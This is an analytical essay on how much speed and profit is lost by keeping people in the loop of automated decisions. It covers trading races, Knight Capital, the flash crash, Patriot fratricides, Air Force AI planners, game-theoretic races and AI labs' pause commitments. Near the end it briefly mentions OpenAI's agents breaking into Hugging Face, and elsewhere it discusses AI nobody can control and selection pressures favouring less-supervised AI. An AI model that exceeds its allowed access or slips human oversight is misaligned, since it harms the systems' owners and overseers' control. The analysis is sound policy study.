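An average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median lead was 46 microseconds. The races on one share took up 0.043 seconds of the day in total but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

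The London figures are more than ten years old, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds gaps on the same scale between orders at CME, the large Chicago futures exchange. Races are the most likely explanation, but the public data can't confirm this because they don't include failed orders.

A person takes about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, more than 5,000 times the median margin. A firm that asked someone to approve each order would therefore lose essentially every race, and its retained throughput in this business would be close to zero. It couldn't safely post prices either, because faster firms would trade at its old prices while someone was approving the new ones.

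But 78% of trading in those shares, by value, happened outside races, and many investors don't need to win races. A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares over a day can have a manager approve the purchase and let software split it into thousands of small orders. The fund loses little if the manager takes five minutes to decide.

The races themselves do investors little good. An average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total at around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Firms that post prices recover what they lose in these races by charging everyone else slightly more to trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm has to pay for speed, and competition eliminates the profits.

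Exchanges could instead collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would earn nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Firms would lose less by being slightly slower, but people still could not approve each order if the interval were a fraction of a second.

### Limits that people set in advance

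American regulators rely on software checks rather than asking people to approve orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its *market access rule* in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. According to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, the rule is meant to stop a broker from endangering its own finances, other firms or the integrity of trading. The broker has to limit the credit and capital it puts at risk. Its software has to block orders that would exceed those limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones.

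People therefore decide how much the firm may lose, and software checks each order against that limit. The check is simple arithmetic, so it takes far less time than a person would, though even a microsecond matters when firms race to trade first. The rule applies to every such broker, so none can legally gain an edge by skipping the check.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, showed what can happen without a working limit. The firm had installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August 2012, some customer orders set off an old, defective function still in its system. The function couldn't recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. According to the SEC's order, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares, while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares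 it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had people who could have stopped the system. Before the market opened, its software sent employees 97 emails about an error, but they weren't marked as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Once trading began, technology staff tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm's risk-monitoring tool wasn't connected to its order system, so exceeding the firm's capital limits didn't stop the orders.

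Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. If its unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $100 million after about 40 seconds. A limit that halted the system at that point would have kept the loss to around $7 million, assuming Knight lost the same proportion of its positions. A supervisor would have struggled to notice the problem in 40 seconds, let alone understand it.

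Automatic limits also stop trading when nothing is wrong. Suppose a firm earns $1 million in a trading day of six and a half hours, and each false alarm stops it for 15 minutes. Each false alarm costs about $38,000, so preventing one loss the size of Knight's would pay for about 12,000 of them, enough for one every trading day for 47 years. Limits are more likely to stop trading on busy days, when stopping costs a firm the most. But even if each false alarm cost ten times as much, preventing one such loss would pay for about 1,200.

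A firm that relies on limits therefore gives up little of the speed or profit of full delegation, but the limits have to be connected to the system and tight enough to matter. Knight paid a $12 million fine in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

### Five seconds without trading

One firm's limits can't stop a collapse caused by many firms reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators traced the crash to an investor who set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect against a fall in share prices.

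The investor chose to sell through an algorithm instead of having a person manage the sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other firms traded more, the algorithm sold faster, even if falling prices were the reason for the extra trading. A person made the main decision, to sell, but set no limit on the price.

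The E-Mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of *stop-loss* orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level and can push it low enough to trigger more of them. During the pause, firms could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and buying interest increased.

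The pause delayed very little trading. Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate for CME, gave a volume of about 1.6 million contracts for the hour that included the crash. At that average rate, five seconds of trading is about 2,200 contracts, or 0.04% of the 5.7 million traded that day. If the market was ten times as busy during the pause, the pause delayed about 22,000 contracts, or 0.4%. Most of those orders could still go through five seconds later.

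The losses that the pause prevented are harder to estimate, because nobody knows how far the price would have fallen without it. Most of the money that sellers lose in a sudden fall goes to the buyers, so only part of the fall counts as damage. The timing suggests that the pause helped. The contract reached its low for the day just as trading stopped, and a presentation by the SEC and the futures regulator (2010) dates the rebound from the halt. But a price that had fallen that fast might have bounced anyway. The recovery was also incomplete. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders stood behind those prices than before.

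A five-second pause gives trading software enough time to place new orders, but hardly gives people enough time to find out what has happened. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on the day of the crash but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A 15-minute halt would give managers time to decide whether to keep their algorithms running. It would have delayed about 400,000 contracts that day, based on the average rate for the hour of the crash. That is 7% of the day's volume, but a far smaller share of a year's.

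### Missiles that arrive together

In missile defence, an incoming missile can kill operators who take too long to approve a launch. A warhead falling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. Defensive systems such as the American Patriot therefore have a mode in which the software launches unless an operator stops it, as well as one in which an operator approves each launch.

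Suppose ten missiles arrive together, the battery has one minute to respond, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each target. If the operator must approve every launch, the battery can fire at only four missiles and the other six get through. In automatic mode, the battery fires at all ten while the operator looks for mistakes. The operator can still check only four targets in that minute, so if one of the ten is actually a friendly aircraft, the chance of catching the error in time is at best 40%. Supervision keeps nearly all of the system's speed, but people can catch errors only on the targets they have time to check.

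American policy allows this arrangement. The latest published version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. In an *operator-supervised* weapon, people can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, which is looser than requiring approval of every shot. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and don't target people, are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

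In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says the directive has always kept a human operator "in the loop". That is misleading if it means that someone approves each attack, because the directive's definitions include weapons that attack without that approval. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with other kinds.

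In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. Under that definition, people must be able to supervise a system and stop it, but they don't have to approve its actions in advance.

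CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, recommends that the new directive cover the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them, as well as the weapons. Otherwise a commander could be supervising a drone while software that the directive doesn't treat as a weapon made the important choice. The analysis also describes an obstacle to human approval besides speed. Drones in Ukraine depend on a constant link to their operators, which jamming can cut. A drone that has to wait for approval is useless once it loses that link, however much time its operator has.

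The labour saving is large even if people keep the decision to fire. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides. If software replaced everyone except the commander, the army would keep 67% to 83% of the labour saved by full delegation. The commander could also avoid the jamming problem by approving a specific target before the drone took off, much as a fund manager approves a purchase before the software splits it up.

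### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery got no reply to its electronic request for identification. The soldiers believed the missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

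The inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery did not have its normal communications equipment. The inquiry concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

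So a person did approve the shot at the Tornado. Automation bias may have played a part, but the soldiers also had little other information and thought they were about to die. Asking for approval gave the aircraft little protection because the people approving saw the software's wrong classification.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in a 2005 report. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in a war zone with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the software millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. With that many opportunities, even a very low error rate could be fatal.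 The board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

The choice of mode should depend on how many missiles are coming. Only nine missiles came in the whole campaign, so operators would seldom have had more than a few to consider at once, and taking longer over each would have weakened the defence only slightly. In a mass attack, waiting for operators to approve each shot could mean losing a city. A battery could switch to automatic fire only when there are more incoming targets than its operators can check, and switch back afterwards. That would keep most of the gain in speed and limit the time in which a mistake could go unnoticed. But an enemy could send decoys to force the battery into automatic mode while friendly aircraft were nearby.

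### Battle plans that officers choose

People have more time to decide when planning an attack or a defence. The US Air Force has tested AI planners in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, in which software drafts options for officers to work with.

In the second experiment, in Las Vegas in summer 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it, as Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Two companies' programs each proposed more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, they were about as accurate as people. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says one change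 to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90%.

The third experiment, in September 2025, tested complete courses of action, which specify the aircraft, fuel, timing, routes and risks. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI drafted them in under a minute and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

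These figures may overstate how well the software performs. The 97% is from the best of several tools, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover a scenario this complex. The Air Force was testing tools it wants to use, and its announcements don't include the number of plans the judges assessed. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* refers to invented details in the software's output.

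The Air Force also hasn't published how long officers took to choose among the plans, which we need to know to compare this arrangement with full delegation. The table uses three invented values for that time. It assumes that officers take equally long to choose whether people or AI drafted the plans, and that AI drafts them in one minute. The last column adds a fixed 30 minutes for aircraft to reach the target.

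| Time an officer takes to choose | People draft, officer chooses | AI drafts, officer chooses | Retained savings | Retained throughput, planning only | Retained throughput, with 30 minutes' flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 min | 2 min | 95% | 50% | 97% |
| 5 minutes | 24 min | 6 min | 78% | 17% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 34 min | 16 min | 55% | 6% | 67% |

The 18 minutes saved on drafting remain in every row, because the officer chooses after the draft is done. A rival could save the time the officer takes to choose by leaving the choice to the AI. If the aircraft need half an hour to arrive, a quick choice adds almost nothing to the delay. If the weapon is already overhead, or the target is about to move, the choice is most of the delay.

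Officers can keep choosing quickly only if they see a few options. The second experiment produced 6,000 solutions, or about 300 per problem, and an officer who read each of those 300 for 30 seconds would need two and a half hours. Something therefore has to cut the 300 to three or four, and if software does this, it makes much of the choice before the officer sees any options.

The gain in quality should also survive. If 97% of the best system's plans are viable, an officer who picked one at random would nearly always get one that works, and careful reading could raise the success rate by at most three percentage points. An officer who can recognise a bad plan adds much more when the tool is right only 70% of the time. The 48% figure raises some doubt about whether officers can do this, though people often find it easier to spot a flaw in a plan than to write a good one.

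Viability is also a narrow test, because a plan can have enough fuel and the right aircraft and still strike a target that a commander would rather leave alone because of nearby civilians or the risk of widening the war. The Air Force's published figures don't measure how well officers made those judgements, or whether they made them at all when the software's plan looked sound.

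## Whether a small gain from full delegation means weak pressure to defect

A rival may leave people out of decisions even when it gains little by doing so, because in some contests a lead of a few per cent decides who wins. Suppose officers take one minute to choose among an AI's battle plans and the aircraft then need half an hour to arrive. The officers keep about 97% of the speed of full delegation, but that doesn't show that restraint will last. Retained savings and retained throughput compare two actors at a single moment, while rivals respond to each other for years.

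### A game that rivals play every year

Economists often describe this situation with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two rivals each choose between restraint and full delegation, and four letters stand for what an actor gets in a year:

- *R* (reward): both keep people at the decision points.
- *T* (temptation): it delegates fully while its rival holds back.
- *P* (punishment): both delegate fully.
- *S* (sucker's payoff): it holds back while its rival delegates fully.

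The dilemma arises when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each actor then does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back than if both delegated.

If the rivals meet only once, both delegate. If they meet every year, each can hold back for as long as the other does, and delegate for good once the other has. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much an actor values next year's payoff compared with this year's. Restraint brings *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Defecting brings *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is worth at least as much when:

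*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Suppose that *R* is 100 and *P* is 60. If defecting yields 105, the threshold is 5/45, or 0.11, so even an actor that valued next year's payoff at an eighth of this year's would not defect. If defecting yields 140, the threshold is 40/80, or 0.5. With these numbers, a small gain from full delegation does mean weak pressure to defect.

Mistakes further weaken the temptation to defect. If an actor that delegates fully has a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that lowers its payoff by 40, *T* falls from 105 to 101 and the threshold falls from 0.11 to about 0.02. If the chance is one in eight, the actor gains nothing by defecting.

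A weak temptation also makes an agreement easier to police. Suppose a defector collects *T* every year until its rival finds out. Restraint then pays if the yearly chance of detection is at least:

(1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*) / (*δ*(*R* − *P*))

Deterring an actor with a *δ* of 0.9 requires at least a 1.4% chance per year of catching a cheat if defecting yields 105, and 11% if it yields 140. Inspectors who would catch a cheat only about once in 70 years could therefore sustain the first agreement.

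The size of the temptation can't settle the question by itself, because the threshold also depends on *P*, the payoff to each actor when both delegate fully. If *P* were 98, the threshold for a temptation of 105 would be 5/7, or 0.71. If it were 100, no amount of patience would be enough, because neither actor would lose anything when the other also delegated fully. A *P* of 60 is plausible when full delegation by everyone endangers the actors themselves, for example through accidents between armies or an AI that nobody can control. It is less plausible in ordinary business. If two software firms both stop reviewing code, much of the harm may fall on their users, as the harm in Michigan fell on claimants.

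Meeting the threshold also makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two patient rivals will both delegate if each expects the other to, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

### Leads that grow

In the game above, a defector gains the same amount each year. If it can invest the gain in growing faster, its lead builds up. Over ten years, an actor that grows by 25% a year becomes 9.3 times as large, and one that grows by 20% becomes 6.2 times as large. If they start at the same size, the faster one is 4% ahead after one year and 50% ahead after ten.

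Not every gain compounds like this. A robotaxi company that stopped using remote agents would save about 74 cents a trip, but the saving would not grow each year unless the company used it to expand faster than its rivals. Gains are most likely to compound in AI research, because it produces tools for doing more AI research. Pistillo and colleagues quote AI companies that expect an early advantage to become a lasting lead.

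Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether that feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given ability. Higher efficiency affects further progress directly, usually by making new ideas harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI better at research. The *total elasticity* combines the two effects. It is the percentage by which progress speeds up when efficiency rises by 1%:

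total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI's ability × effect of AI's ability on research)

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with no additional researchers or chips, but below 1 it slows unless people keep adding them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total would pass 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. They think the figure has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

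In the same kind of model, suppose two laboratories start level, one does research 5% faster because it has dropped its human approvals, and the total elasticity *E* stays constant below 1. The faster laboratory's lead in efficiency then approaches a limit of 1.05<sup>1/(1 − *E*)</sup>. This limit is about 10% when *E* is 0.5 and 63% when *E* is 0.9. If *E* is 1 or above, the lead has no limit. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is therefore mildly reassuring about small leads today, but a modest rise in the elasticity could let them grow much larger.

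Compounding gains can also remove careful actors without anyone deciding to defect. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies works like natural selection. Those that delegate more to AI grow faster and others copy them, so over time the most common AI systems will be the ones that spread best rather than those most useful to people. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about institutions, where they expect decision-makers who resist replacing people to be "displaced by those who do not".

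How fast this happens depends on the gap in growth rates. If firms that delegate fully begin with a tenth of a market and grow by 25% a year while the others grow by 20%, they take 54 years to reach half. If the firms that delegate fully grow by 40% instead, they take 14 years. A small gain from full delegation therefore gives a society decades to respond, unless AI speeds up growth everywhere and shortens the wait.

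*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that people expect steady displacement because they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A long interruption would also slow the selection.

### Contests with one winner

A small lead matters more when the winner takes the whole prize. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula in which an actor's chance of winning depends on its own strength, *x*, its rival's strength, *y*, and an exponent, *r*:

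chance of winning = *x*<sup>*r*</sup> / (*x*<sup>*r*</sup> + *y*<sup>*r*</sup>)

The exponent sets how reliably the stronger side wins. At 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. At very high values, the stronger side almost always wins, even if its advantage is small. In the table, full delegation gives an actor a 5% edge, and the prize is worth 200, so two restrained actors expect 100 each. *P* stays at 60.

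| Exponent | Chance of winning with a 5% edge | Expected payoff from defecting (*T*) | *δ* needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 102 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 62% | 124 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 99% | 198 | 0.71 |

The same 5% edge produces a trivial temptation to defect in the top row and an enormous one in the bottom row. Trading firms, whose races can be decided by a few millionths of a second, are close to the bottom row. Legal advice is nearer the top, because clients choose on trust and price as well as speed. If winning once ends the rivalry for good, there is no later round in which to punish a defector, so *δ* is effectively zero and any temptation is enough to make defecting worthwhile.

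Many people fear that the race to build the most powerful AI is a contest of this kind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger.

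In the model, let *μ* be the range over which the teams' capabilities vary and *e* their enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning to 1 if it cares only about winning itself. If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller. With full enmity, the teams take every precaution when *μ* is 2 or more, but choose a safety level of only 0.25 when *μ* is 0.5. So even bitter rivals have reason to be careful if skill matters much more than cutting corners. A small gain from cutting corners therefore makes teams much more careful than a large one would, unless they are so evenly matched that any saving could decide the race.

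### A reviewer who becomes the slowest step

The gain from removing people also grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a task takes 105 minutes, including five for a person's sign-off. Dropping the sign-off raises output by 5%, so *T* is 105 when *R* is 100. If AI then does the other 100 minutes of work eight times as fast, that work takes 12.5 minutes, and dropping the same five-minute sign-off raises output by 40%. *T* is now 140 when *R* is 100, and the threshold has risen from 0.11 to 0.5. This would take three years if AI doubled the speed of the other work every year. Pistillo and colleagues call this effect the growing opportunity cost of holding back on automation.

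A strong incentive to defect later can also weaken an agreement now. Suppose both rivals are certain that restraint will collapse in year four, whatever they do before then. In year three, neither can deter the other by threatening to delegate fully from year four on, because that will happen anyway, so both delegate in year three. The same reasoning then applies to year two and year one. In practice nobody knows the date, which helps restraint, but an agreement that looks safe on this year's figures may still be fragile if both sides expect a larger gain from defecting next year.

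### What holds the pressure down

These arguments rest on the assumptions that the other steps can keep getting faster, that nobody penalises a defector, that customers don't care and that rivals can't catch up, each of which is false in some cases.

Some slow steps are outside the control of the firm that wants to remove them. A drug trial can't go faster than the disease progresses, and a client replies when she is ready. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of computing power for experiments, of data and of human research judgement among the things that could hold up AI research. If the 100 minutes of other work in the example could never fall below 50, dropping the sign-off would never gain more than 10%, and the threshold would never pass 0.2. But firms spend heavily to remove such obstacles, and a step that nobody can shorten now may be easy to shorten in ten years.

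Rules can remove the advantage of defecting by binding every competitor, as the American requirement for automatic limits on orders does for brokers. Liability can also remove it, and works best when the gain is small. If a regulator catches one defector in ten, the fine has to be ten times the gain. With a gain of 5 on a yearly output of 100, a fine of half a year's output is enough. With a gain of 40, the fine would have to be four years' output, and many firms would go bankrupt before paying it.

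Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep such rules strict. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people will have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. Existing law also gives firms a reason to prefer AI, because employing people involves payroll taxes and safety standards that mostly don't apply to AI.

Customers may pay for oversight if they value it more than it costs. Keeping remote agents for a robotaxi would add 74 cents to a trip, which many passengers would accept. Expert review would add about $86 to an office document that costs less than a dollar without it. A client might pay that for a contract but not for a routine memo.

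Staff can also reward companies for acting responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when new recruits had joined because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top. He is describing his own company and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

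Finally, a lead is worth less if others can copy it. If the slower actor in the growth example could always adopt what its rival had a year earlier, the lead would stop growing at 25%, after about five and a half years. With a six-month delay, it would stop growing at 12%. A published method is easier to copy than a factory or a stock of chips.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case for expecting weak pressure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. They also think poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be worth deploying, so companies will have commercial reasons to keep control of it. Regulators can deal with the industries where those reasons are too weak. They expect much of people's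 future work to be directing and checking AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over whether human control improves the result or only delays it. The record of driverless cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it improves the result. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later. The experiment with permission prompts supports the opposing view, because the testers added almost nothing to an automatic check. A company with reviewers like those would lose little by dropping them, even if it cared only about safety.

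### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have already had to choose between keeping a commitment and keeping their position in a race. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

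Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such promise. An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development of a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. The appendix does not promise a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when Anthropic would lose the most by waiting. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

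The company attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find it impossible to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition".

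The costs in this case roughly fit the hopeful claim. Anthropic says it put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own, at reasonable cost. It kept its promise to maintain them but made the more expensive future measures depend on what others do. This is weak evidence, though, because the cost estimates are Anthropic's own, and dropping safeguards it had already built would have saved less than avoiding new ones.

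The threshold formula also leaves out what Anthropic feared, which was holding back alone (*S*), not missing the gain from racing ahead of a careful rival (*T*). *S* doesn't appear in the formula because the formula assumes that both rivals start by trusting each other. Suppose instead that an actor isn't sure its rival is holding back. With a *δ* of 0.9, a temptation of 105 and the other payoffs as before, restraint is worth 355 more than defecting if the rival also holds back. If the rival is already delegating, restraint loses the difference between *P* and *S* before the actor finds out and follows. If that difference is 10, restraint is the better choice as long as the actor sees at least a 3% chance that the rival is holding back. If it is 500, because a year's delay could lose the actor its place in the market, the chance must be at least 58%, even though the gain from defecting is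 still 5%.

Anthropic changed its policy because of a loss it expected, and it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### Whether the promise was ever binding

The change drew criticism from people who had taken the promise literally. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless.

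Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the second version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They were critical of the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because the old one gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the additional reporting that Anthropic introduced. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring its board to approve the release of its most capable models.

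Waiting for a board's approval would lose little at the present pace of development, but the losses from an open-ended pause could have no upper limit.

The new policy may even be the better strategy for getting rivals to hold back, because a company that holds back whatever others do gives them no reason to do the same. The threshold formula depends on each side promising to hold back as long as the other does. But Anthropic's version of that promise is hard to activate, because the company needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and a single secretive one can keep the promise from taking effect.

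### The calls to slow down together

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. His September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He has said pacing doesn't mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

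Both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Republic World reports that they also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and that OpenAI says its September pause hurt its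 competitive position.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on better models during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei says this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in his essay, but that it gives researchers more time to study a model before it helps build the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

This wait probably slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. With a two-week wait, the company would lose about 2.3 days' worth of research and keep 98% of its pace. With a 60-day wait, it would lose ten days' worth and keep 92%. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would keep 94% of its pace with the two-week wait and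 75% with the 60-day wait.

The six-week training delay has a larger effect at first. If AI capabilities double about every four months, as Pistillo and colleagues report, a rival that kept going would be about 27% ahead, unless Anthropic made up the time. But a single delay leaves a company a fixed number of weeks behind and doesn't lower its rate of progress, so it doesn't compound as a permanent slowdown would.

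*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price is a poor measure of what pausing cost the company, since investors may have read the pause as a sign that the models were powerful. Still, the jump is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets immediately punish a company for caution.

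The calls for restraint fit a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides prefer joint restraint to a race and neither wants to hold back alone for long. They also fit a less generous explanation, that leading companies favour rules smaller ones would struggle to meet. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a pace he helps to set. Amodei rules out stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would therefore slow down only as far as a lead over them allowed.

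Neither company has proposed a list of decisions that people must always keep, but a joint slowdown would still help protect such decisions. If AI research takes months because everyone has agreed on a pace, a few days of human approval add relatively little delay, and the gain that tempts a company to skip them doesn't grow from 5% to 40%.

### Gains that nobody has measured

An actor decides whether to defect based on what it thinks it could gain. If the true gain from defecting is 5% but both rivals believe it is 40%, they will act as if the threshold were 0.5. An actor with a *δ* of 0.4 would then break an agreement that it would have kept if it had known the true gain.

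Companies can easily overestimate the gain from full delegation. For example, a company might see that Anthropic's agents spend 80% of their time waiting and conclude that removing people would make the work five times as fast. No AI company has published how long its people take over major decisions, so each has to guess how much time its rivals would save by skipping them. Companies can also underestimate what they could lose by defecting. OpenAI probably didn't plan for weeks of paused training before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

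The measured gain matters more than the perceived gain over the long run, because growth doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A firm that drops its reviewers and gains 5% a year in growth will slowly take over its market even if its competitors never notice why. But that takes decades, and a firm that fears falling behind can change its policy in a month. Where the measured gain is small, the perceived gain is likely to matter more.

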